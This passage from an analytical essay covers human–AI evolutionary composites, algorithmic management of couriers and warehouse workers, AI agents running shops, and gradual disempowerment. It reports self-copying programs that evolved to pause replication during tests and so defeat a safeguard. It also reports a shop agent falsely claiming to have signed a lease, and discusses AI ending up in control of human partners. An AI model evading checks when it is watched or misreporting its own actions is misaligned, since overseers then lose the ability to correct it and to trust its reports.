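| Compliers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per complier | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Offspring per non-complier | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Compliers in the next generation | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

The share of compliers falls in each group but rises overall, because the group with more of them grows much faster. Price's equation shows how the two effects add up:

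*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)]

The left side is mean fitness, *w̄*, times the change in the overall share of compliers, Δ*z̄*. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The between-group term, Cov(*W*, *Z*), is the covariance between each group's average fitness and its share of compliers. The within-group term, E[Cov(*w*, *z*)], is the covariance between individual fitness and compliance inside each group, averaged over the groups. Here *z* is 1 for a complier and 0 for anyone else.

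Average fitness is 1.64 in group A and 1.16 in group B, so the mean is 1.4. Group A's share of compliers is 0.3 above the average and its fitness is 0.24 above the average, while group B is below by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 0.24 = +0.072. Within each group, the variance in compliance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and complying lowers fitness by 0.2, so the within-group term is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. The two terms add up to +0.040. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 1.4 shows that the share of compliers rises by about 0.029, from 50 to 52.9 per cent.

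The outcome depends heavily on how people are distributed between the groups. If both groups start with 50 per cent compliers, the between-group term is zero and the overall share of compliers falls to 46.4 per cent. If all the compliers are in one group, there is no variation within groups and their overall share rises to 64.3 per cent. A body is close to the second case because its cells all descend from one fertilised egg and differ very little genetically.

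If groups A and B keep growing under the same rules, the overall share of compliers peaks at about 60 per cent after five generations and then declines towards zero, because their share within each group keeps falling. Compliers need a steady supply of new groups that differ from one another to last, which means the groups themselves have to reproduce.

A positive between-group term doesn't prove that belonging to a group affects reproduction. If tall people had more children wherever they lived, groups with more tall people would grow faster, and the term would be positive even though the groups had no effect. The equation would still be correct, but the reason one group does better than another has to be investigated separately.

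### How groups begin to reproduce

Selection between groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, since it only works once they do. Rainey proposes that their surroundings can make them reproduce at first, which he calls scaffolding. In his example, bacteria in a pond can get enough oxygen only at the surface, where they grow in mats around reeds. Each mat eventually gets too heavy and sinks. Cells from a surviving mat then drift to the bare reed and start a new one. No cell has evolved to do this, but the reeds' spacing lets mats have offspring that resemble them. Cells that grow slowly and produce more glue make longer-lasting mats, which can found more new ones.

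Two of Rainey's colleagues, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, built a scaffold in the laboratory with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and took two samples of about a hundred cells from each to start the next 60. When they picked at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest wells, the red cells survived and the mixtures stayed yellow.

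This shows that selection between communities can overcome selection within them, but the communities relied entirely on the researchers to reproduce. Rainey expects that the strains would eventually evolve ways of staying together without help. In mathematical models, communities keep producing similar offspring after the scaffold is removed, which supports his view, but the red and green bacteria have not yet done so.

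### Persistent, replicating and inherited AI

Laws and customs could be a scaffold for people. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device, and requires parents to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. Each child would inherit its parents' genes and an AI that had adapted to its parents, so pairs of person and AI would vary, reproduce and resemble the pairs they came from, even if the AI was not in anyone's DNA. Rainey expects that over many generations people would come to depend on their AI so much that the law would no longer be necessary. He thinks the arrangement would work best if only one parent's AI were copied, by analogy with mitochondria, where inheritance from one parent prevents harmful conflicts between different kinds in the same cell.

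Rainey considers why AI systems should be any different from hammers, which families also hand down. People and hammers have shaped each other, but a hammer hardly responds to its user. An AI system can learn from its user and immediately change what the user does next, so the two could adapt to each other far more quickly.

Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) extended the question from personal devices to AI throughout society, which already affects what people see, choose and believe. According to heise online's *Research*, their examples include the choice of a partner. That example is the most relevant to evolution because partner choice affects who has children with whom.

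*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes the possibilities by what reproduces. Persistent AI has no offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, because companies retrain and update them and keep the improvements. Such a system could greatly change which people do well, and Rainey imagines institutions that let people have children only if they use a particular kind of AI. But everyone would be adapting to the same lasting system, much as people in a cold country adapt to its climate. Human–AI composites would not form a population with offspring of their own, so selection could not improve them as units.

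Replicating AI would form its own lineages, and people could then enter partnerships with them like the one that produced the complex cell. This could bring serious conflict. Rainey's essay describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to keep fast-replicating mutants out of a population of simple self-copying programs. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Mutants soon evolved that stopped replicating during the test and resumed once back in the main population. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, and mutants evolved that got past this too. These tiny programs were unlike modern AI systems, but they show that selection can defeat a safeguard without anyone intending it.

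Inherited AI, as in the law about children's devices, would reproduce when people do. With either inherited or replicating AI, composites of people and AI could have offspring that resemble them, and so could become new evolutionary individuals. Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for what he calls an *autogenic* transition, which begins with something a lineage has itself produced. Biology has at least one partial precedent. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some cancers that began as an animal's own cells now pass from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages. They show that a lineage can produce a new evolving population, but they still harm their hosts, so they don't show that the two will merge.

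### Companies that could have offspring

Rainey's most practical example involves companies rather than families. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's AI contained its routines, accumulated knowledge, and training and decision-making methods, someone could copy that AI to another city, recruit new people there and get a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour the business–AI composites that most reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects these companies to select, train and keep people who go along with the AI's routines. These people would be like the compliers in the Price example, except that they would join the composite by being hired rather than by being born into it.

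Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, explains why organisations might soon become evolving individuals. Organisations rarely replicate today because training people and transferring a structure take a lot of resources. AI agents could learn from the people they work with and then copy themselves, so replication would take far fewer resources. Organisations that couldn't earn enough would leave no copies. Schönfeldt adds that political and religious organisations might develop in the same way. His results are preliminary and theoretical, so the idea still needs evidence from actual companies.

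A fast-food chain can have hundreds of nearly identical restaurants built from one manual, but head office opens them all. If one restaurant finds a better way to fry potatoes, it has no offspring to inherit the method, and other restaurants adopt it only if head office changes the manual. The chain has grown, much as a tree grows new branches. Similarly, a company that copies its AI to a new city and keeps control of the copy has only grown. Separate lineages would form only if the copies kept their own improvements, made further copies, and succeeded or failed independently. Most owners have little reason to create future rivals this way, although a supplier might sell the same AI to several owners.

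Employees would also be unusual parts because they would join the company from outside, as young Hawaiian bobtail squid pick up glowing bacteria from seawater after hatching. The bacteria can live without the squid, and employees can resign and have their children elsewhere. While they can, people's reproduction remains independent of the company's, so the two have not completed the transition to a single individual. The composite could still evolve and put more and more pressure on the people in it.

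### Which partner would be in control

Rainey warns that if a human–AI composite became an individual, people would not control it merely because they had made the AI. In his account of the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the subordinate mitochondrion. Selection on the composite would favour whatever arrangement worked best, regardless of where the parts came from. The controlling role would go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. People could end up like mitochondria, in a role Rainey calls "essential but subordinate".

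This argument convincingly shows that inventing AI doesn't guarantee our control over it, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to take control. That depends on which part carries the instructions for making the next composite. With inherited devices, the AI is copied because a person has a child, so the AI is in roughly the position of the bacterium that became mitochondria. With copied companies, the AI carries the design and people are recruited to fit it, so people resemble the mitochondria.

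Control within a cell isn't entirely one-sided either, since signals from the mitochondria can trigger the death of the whole cell. Rainey says that who serves whom would be partly a matter of perspective, because both partners would have lost the ability to reproduce alone. He adds that people in such a union would probably have little awareness of their ancestors' independence. If so, they would be poor judges of what they had lost, a problem that reverse adaptation also raised.

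### How far present AI is from a transition

People and AI have begun to divide labour, and some people now find it hard to work without AI, but people and AI have no joint offspring. Hundreds of millions of people use a small number of models, and an update to a model reaches all its users at about the same time. Some assistants store information about each user, but parents don't normally pass that information on to their children. Rainey points out that parents do pass on phones, apps and subscriptions. These are weak forms of heredity, because a teenager can replace all of them within a year or two.

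Some AI models have a kind of ancestry. Developers take a model that anyone can download, train it further and publish the result, and other developers build on the versions they find most useful. The models therefore vary, inherit traits from earlier models and are copied at different rates, much as Butler described for machines in general. But the descendants of a model have no particular connection with the descendants of its users, so models and users don't form a composite lineage.

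Human reproduction isn't tied to particular AI systems either. Dating apps may influence who meets whom, but couples can have children whichever app they use, or without one. To change this, an institution would have to make having children depend on an AI system, or require parents to pass one on to their children. People would notice such a rule and could oppose it. This fits the view in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

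Slow human generations are another obstacle. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, but 35 human generations, at about 27 years each, would take more than 900 years. AI companies replace their leading models at least once a year, so by the time a child born today grows up, none of the systems its parents used could still exist. Rainey replies that devices and operating systems can change as long as what the algorithms have learned about people is passed on. For this to work, a system built in the 2050s would have to use what a system built in the 2020s had learned and behave in a recognisably similar way. Copied companies would largely avoid the problem, because they could hire a new set of people within weeks.

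Rainey seems to have become more cautious. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable", but in 2026 he described his analysis as speculative. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's later paper sets out the conditions for recognising a transition and does not predict one. The most important condition, that the composite reproduces, is not currently met.

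### The cultural group as the new individual

Other researchers think a transition may already be under way, but one in which the cultural group becomes the evolutionary individual. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed research on how genes and culture have influenced each other. They concluded that culture can adapt faster than genes, and that it does so mainly through organised groups. They argue that people are moving from genetic to cultural inheritance, and that the group is taking the person's place as the evolutionary individual.

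Waring and Wood developed this idea further in a 2025 BioScience paper. A child with appendicitis, for example, now survives because their society has surgeons and hospitals, whatever genes the child has. According to Nautilus, Waring and Wood suggest that people will become still more dependent on groups, until societies are "superorganisms" that adapt through cultural change. They also propose ways to measure the speed of the shift from genes to culture.

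Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looked for signs of a transition in the last 12,000 years. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherer societies had perhaps two to four distinct roles, while a current American government list has 5,412 occupations. Carmel also estimates that since the first city-states, nearly 6,000 years ago, hardly any small group has had all the skills it would need to leave and survive entirely on its own. Size, specialisation and this inability to separate also increased when single cells evolved into bodies and solitary insects into colonies.

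Carmel found one large difference between human societies and bodies or insect colonies. In bodies and insect colonies, the earliest specialisation is in reproduction, and it appears in groups of only a few hundred. Ant colonies, for instance, have queens and sterile workers. No human society has developed anything similar, even with a billion members. Carmel suggests that a cultural transition may not need reproductive specialisation, because societies can change through learning without some people having more children than others.

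This removes the difficulty only if societies reproduce, and they rarely do. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) builds on an argument by the biologist Daniel McShea, who uses Leigh Van Valen's distinction between selection for lasting longer, for growing and for leaving offspring. Only selection for leaving offspring produces complex adaptations, because many variants compete at once and later generations keep building on the best. Societies mostly last or grow. An empire that absorbs another gets bigger, but it doesn't leave young empires that inherit its peculiarities. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly objects to counting growth as reproductive success, saying that a large tree isn't fitter for having more cells.

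Cultural groups also have unclear boundaries. A person can belong to a nation, a religion and an international company at the same time and learn from members of all three, whereas a liver cell belongs to one body. McShea notes that people's specialisation is mostly behavioural and usually reversible, so an accountant can retrain as a nurse. He admits that his judgements are impressionistic, since nobody has good figures for how often societies reproduce.

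Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, distinguish the appearance of a new system of inheritance from the appearance of a new individual, which often coincide but need not. One half of Waring and Wood's claim could therefore be true without the other. There is good evidence that people rely more and more on cultural inheritance, but much weaker evidence that this has made groups into individuals.

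If the cultural group were the new individual, people would still be parts, and machines would be among the things that groups pass on. This would be closer to the system picture than to the tool picture, but AI would have no special role. People might also have more influence over the group than over a self-copying AI, because the group would pass on mostly what people had learned and taught.

### Subordination without a transition

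Carmel proposes several ways to test the idea that societies are becoming individuals. One prediction is that society will win a growing share of its conflicts with people, which could be checked against the results of court cases between citizens and the state. That share is very close to a measure of subordination, but it could rise even if society were not becoming an individual, for example because a government had weakened the courts.

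An organisation can subordinate people whether or not it is an evolving individual. An army has no offspring in the biological sense, yet it can send a conscript to die. A farm controls the breeding of its dairy cows, though the cows and the farmer have not become a single organism. The objections to Rainey's composites and to the cultural group are therefore not evidence that people are safe from subordination.

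A completed transition would have more effect on how long subordination lasted. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of potential, and losing the ability to live or reproduce independently would be one way to make that loss permanent. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of the genes they would need to live on their own, whereas most conscripts who survive a war can go home afterwards.

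## Work in which software directs people

In many workplaces, software now does much of a foreman's job. It tells people what to do next, times them while they do it, and helps decide what happens to those who fall behind. Researchers call this *algorithmic management*. In the factories Marx described, workers had to keep up with machines, but a person still had to notice who was slow. If people are already parts of a technological system, these workplaces are a likely place to find them.

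### From measuring to dismissing

Software directs most of a food-delivery courier's work. The courier's phone records their location, how long they wait at the restaurant and which offers they turn down. The platform's software assigns each new order, usually to someone it predicts can deliver it quickly and cheaply. It sets the pace by predicting how long the trip should take and showing the arrival time to both courier and customer. Afterwards it rates the courier, for example by combining customers' scores with punctuality and the share of offers accepted. A low rating can lead to discipline, such as worse orders, later access to the best shifts or the loss of the account.

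Platforms differ in the details and seldom publish them. But penalties affect what the courier does next, and the phone measures that too, so the process forms a loop. A courier who declines an order because of a steep hill and gets worse shifts the following week will probably accept the next order like it. If the software learns its predicted times from past trips, couriers who hurry to protect their ratings also shorten the time it allows everyone else, so the pace can rise without anyone at the company deciding to raise it.

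In December 2023 the French data protection authority described three of the measurements that Amazon's French warehouses took from workers' hand-held scanners. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two flagged gaps between scans, one for gaps of one to ten minutes and the other for longer gaps. In the United States, documents that The Verge published in 2019 described an Amazon system that generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, although the company said supervisors could override it. One Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year.

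Directions from software are orders rather than advice when workers are disciplined for ignoring them. A driver who ignores a satnav loses a few minutes at most, but the satnav's directions would be orders if the driver also lost next week's shifts for ignoring them.

### How many workplaces use it

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from drawing up schedules to penalising poor performance. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind.

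| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The figures for the four European countries are similar, ranging from 76 per cent in Italy to 81 per cent in France. These countries differ from the United States mainly in how many tools each firm has. According to the OECD, 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while European firms most often had three to five.

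These figures count a firm as an adopter whether it only records working hours electronically or uses software to pick people to dismiss, so the survey can't show how many people work inside a complete loop. Across all the countries, only 14 per cent of managers reported software that penalises poor performance, compared with 23 per cent for software that rewards good performance. The American answers are also so uniform that some managers may have said yes to almost every question.

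Workers' own reports are more direct evidence of how much discretion they have. In November 2026 Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reported that over 40 per cent of platform workers described invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The majority who didn't report these things are also relevant evidence, because platform workers are the most likely to meet the full loop.

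### Injuries and ways round the software

It is hard to tell whether the software makes work more dangerous, because the jobs it directs are often hurried and badly paid. *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. It also cites a Dresden study in which German delivery riders averaged almost one traffic accident a year, and newcomers roughly five in their first year. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept unsafe orders. But long hours and inexperience would cause accidents under any manager. To isolate the effect of the ratings, someone would have to compare rated and unrated riders who make similar deliveries.

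Amazon came close to such a comparison by accident early in the pandemic, when it stopped disciplining warehouse workers for being slow. According to a 2024 report by the staff of a US Senate committee, an internal team later concluded that this had reduced injuries and recommended keeping the change, but the company declined. Amazon says a later review found the team's analysis was wrong. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so the drop in injuries might have had other causes. Still, the episode suggests that a company can remove one step of the loop, in this case discipline, and continue to deliver parcels.

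From December 2017, a US rule required most lorries to carry a device that records driving hours automatically, replacing paper logs that drivers could falsify. In 2021 Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small haulage firms, which mostly had to install the device, with the largest ones, which mostly had it already. Drivers at small firms broke the limits on hours much less often, but they did not have fewer accidents, and inspectors cited them more often for speeding and other unsafe driving. Because they could no longer drive longer than the law allowed, they were probably driving faster to cover the same distance.

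Workers can also manipulate the measurements. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were all switching off their apps for a minute or two so that the software would register a shortage of drivers and raise fares. The drivers gained only by acting together, and the companies could respond by changing the software. Resistance can be more effective before the software arrives. The OECD found that in every country it surveyed except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting such software, after cost.

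### AI agents that hire people

A platform's software allocates jobs that customers have ordered. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, can also decide that a job needs doing and look for someone to do it. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people through a programming interface and holds the payment in escrow. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) gives the service's own count of 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists tasks that have been offered there, including taking a photograph, tasting a food product and attending a meeting in person.

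The count measures registrations rather than work obtained, so it is better evidence of people's willingness to work for agents than of how much hiring the agents do. Someone who takes one photograph for an agent is also much less subordinate than a courier who relies on an app to pay rent, because the photographer gives up only a small fee by refusing, while the courier can lose a livelihood.

A shop in San Francisco offers a closer look at an AI employer. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened Andon Market on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how the work was divided:

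| | The agent | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| The business | Chose the stock, prices, opening hours and branding | Told the agent to make a profit, signed the lease and supplied $100,000 |
| Hiring | Advertised the jobs, interviewed by phone and picked the staff | Formally employ the staff and guarantee their pay |
| Attendance | Wrote the policy, gave warnings and arranged extra training | Reminded the agent that the policy existed |
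| The first dismissal | Recommended it | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in the agent's name, gives the agent a larger role. It claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it lacks a tool or faces a strategic question. The agent's statements about itself are not reliable. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it also claimed to have signed the lease, which it could not legally have done.

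The dismissal in August drew headlines about the first person fired by an AI. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so the lateness continued until people at the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first proposed a formal warning and then recommended dismissal. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Amazon's 2019 productivity system was far less sophisticated but far stricter. How harshly software treats people evidently depends less on its capability than on the rules its owners enforce.

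The shop has made sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), though some of that money presumably went on stock and fittings. The agent's mistakes are more informative than the balance. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in.

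Two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something while the agent was offline. A human employee was in the shop but could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to do so. Buying two mugs took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee was able to sell a mug, but the shop's design left that decision to the software even when it wasn't working.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm relies more visibly on its staff's judgement. Another agent, Mona, obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired the baristas, according to Euronews (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the lab's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf for customers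 to see. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

Petersson expects AI to create a lot of value but to be "bottlenecked by physical labour". If he is right, businesses run by AI agents will need people to do physical work for some time. So far they have also needed people to correct the agent, supply the money and take legal responsibility, and those people can close the business whenever they like.

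### When people can't keep up

Software can set the pace of work without giving anyone an order. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues normally check before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

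Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They accounted for changes that affected everyone in the same month by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

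The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. By a rough calculation from these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

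The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss faults that take months to appear. Other evidence suggests that AI-written code takes more work to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds to review such code. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but reviews of AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer.

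Careful human review conflicted with fast output at this company. The company could have hired more reviewers or accepted fewer changes, but it let much of the work bypass human review instead. An executive had set the target and could have set a lower one, so the system's requirements did not force this choice, although it looks like subordination to them.

### Who chooses the targets

People chose the goals in the other cases too. Managers at Amazon decided what pace was too slow, and Andon Labs told its shop agent to make a profit. A courier who obeys an app may be obeying the people who own it, much as a mill hand once obeyed a mill owner who used a foreman and a clock. If so, algorithmic management is a new tool for exercising an old kind of power over people, and blaming the software excuses its owners from responsibility for how it directs workers.

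The OECD survey gives this objection some support. Sixty per cent of managers who use the tools said the tools improved decisions, partly by giving managers more autonomy. If software shifts discretion from workers to their managers, people still have it. But 28 per cent of the managers said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent reported problems following the software's logic. A manager who passes on a recommendation without understanding it exercises little discretion.

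A defender of the system picture can reply that rivals and investors put pressure on owners. A platform that allowed couriers ten more minutes per order might lose customers to a faster one, and then lose its funding. The executive who demanded double output also wasn't the only one making such demands. He and his colleagues mention that Shopify had made using AI effectively a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase had dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt it.

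The large differences between countries are a problem for this reply. American and European firms can buy much the same software, yet managers in the United States are more than twice as likely to report tools that evaluate workers. Laws, unions and attitudes apparently leave firms considerable freedom to decide whether to use such tools. However, many firms compete only with others in their own country. If a German firm's rivals all face the same laws and unions as it does, none of them loses customers by not rating workers.

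Comparing firms that do the same work under different amounts of pressure would be more informative. If a company with no close rivals and no impatient investors ran just as strict a loop, the likely explanation would be that its owners preferred it. If such companies regularly gave workers more time and more say, that would suggest competition was restricting the others. Owners who make large, lasting profits from a strict loop can afford to loosen it. They have much less choice if competition passes nearly all the savings on to customers, although hurrying the courier then still benefits people, namely the customers.

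Businesses owned by their couriers would be an especially good test, because these owners have a strong reason to treat couriers well. CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-delivery cooperatives, shares software that only worker-owned businesses may use commercially. If its members found that they had to time, rate and dismiss one another as strictly as the big platforms do, it would be hard to blame the owners. Such cooperatives have remained small, but this doesn't settle the question, because customers may be unwilling to pay for gentler management or cooperatives may find it hard to raise money.

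### Europe's attempt to change the loop

A law can reduce software's control over workers at every competing company in a market at once. The EU's Platform Work Directive, agreed in 2024, covers ride-hailing and delivery apps as well as platforms for work such as cleaning, care and translation. The EU has an estimated 43 million platform workers, and the European Commission thinks that about one in five of them is wrongly classified as self-employed.

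The Directive restricts several steps of the loop. Platforms may not collect data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, track them off duty, or predict whether they will join a union. They must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate people, and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems substantially. They may not leave a dismissal to software alone, and workers can ask a person to review significant decisions. The Directive is vaguer about pace, since it forbids using the software to put "undue pressure" on workers but sets no limit on speed.

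The EU Platform Work Directive treats a platform as an employer if it directs and controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of control, and that a contract describing the worker as self-employed carries little weight if the app in effect manages them. Legislators have therefore come close to treating the app as a tool, since they attribute its instructions to the company that runs it.

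Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. Human Rights Watch noted that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Poland's draft goes beyond the minimum by letting labour inspectors reclassify workers, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

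Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken it. But the delay isn't strong evidence that platforms are beyond political control, because governments also miss deadlines for laws that have nothing to do with technology. In 2025 the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a law to protect whistle-blowers, and fined Spain, Belgium and Ireland over rules on work-life balance. The Commission can now take similar action over platform work.

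Spain introduced its own presumption of employment for delivery riders in 2021, so the effects have had longer to appear. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo, a larger rival, kept using self-employed riders despite heavy fines and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them. Its parent company expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million. The law eventually changed how a large platform employed its riders, but rivals that complied had to compete for more than three years with a company that ignored it. Glovo's riders now have employment contracts, but the app still assigns their deliveries.

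## What happens to a part that can be replaced

Spain could change how Glovo employs its riders because the company can't deliver food without them. If robots could make the same deliveries for less, Glovo could comply with the law by replacing all its riders.

A person can stop being part of a technological system and still depend on it for food and electricity. While the system needs people, those who run it have a reason to keep them fed, trained and fairly healthy, according to Haff's rule of provision. That reason weakens once people are *replaceable*, meaning that the system could get what they do from something else at no greater cost. People might therefore be needed but subordinate parts only for a time. Even mitochondria can be replaced. One microbe from a chinchilla's gut lost its mitochondria entirely after it acquired bacterial genes that do their one indispensable job.

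Replaceable people are not necessarily abandoned. Most retired people do no paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them. Retirees have savings, votes and younger relatives who care about them. It is less clear how well these protections would hold if nearly everyone had to rely on them.

### What happened to the horses

In 1850 American farms had about 5 million horses and mules. As railways spread, the number of horses rose, because trains brought goods only as far as stations and horses had to haul them the rest of the way. Tractors reduced the number of horses, as the US Department of Agriculture's counts show.

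| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

Cars and lorries replaced horses in cities over much the same period. A long series of machines had made horses more useful, but that did not guarantee that the next machine would.

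Around 1915, American farmers used roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of the land they harvested, to feed horses and mules. The animals had to eat even when idle, whereas a tractor used fuel only when it worked. The economic historian Gregory Clark, writing about British horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), points out that there was always some wage at which they could have kept their jobs, but it no longer paid for their feed. People's wages could also become too low to buy enough food. Economists commonly offer the reassurance that even if machines were better at everything, people could still earn something by doing the work at which they were least far behind, because machines' time is limited too. This argument is sound, but it shows only that wages would stay above zero.

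Owners reduced the number of horses mainly by breeding fewer, though they also sent many to pet-food factories. Americans still keep about 6.6 million horses, according to a 2023 industry estimate that includes horses kept off farms. Nearly all of these are for sport, leisure and company. People will evidently keep horses out of affection, but far fewer than they kept when they needed them.

The comparison fails because people, unlike horses, don't have owners who decide whether to keep them. They vote, own capital, make law and decide for themselves whether to have children. Someone whose job disappears can live on dividends or a state pension, and can help elect a government that raises the pension. But the richest tenth of American households hold about 90% of household-owned shares, so most people would have to rely on votes and laws.

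### How being needed protects people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that votes and laws would themselves weaken as the need for people declined, even if no AI system rebelled. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't move too far from what people need and will put up with. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

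Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. People's share of income then shrinks, along with their influence over what the economy produces. Some companies already profit from harming people, for example by selling something addictive, and AI may pursue that profit more effectively than employees who have doubts about it.

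People could lose out in this way even during a boom. As an invented example, suppose people now do all the spending, 100 units a year. The economy then grows tenfold, but people's share of spending falls to a fifth, so they spend 200. If the prices of manufactured goods don't change, people can buy twice as many. But the supply of land is fixed, so if every buyer spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people can afford only a fifth of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get necessities at all.

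Culture has also needed people, because a custom survives only if people follow it and pass it on. Customs that ruin their followers therefore tend to disappear. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have two or three today. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on a growing share of culture, ideas could spread without being good for anyone who holds them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might never object to this change, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. This possibility is close to Winner's reverse adaptation and is just as hard to demonstrate.

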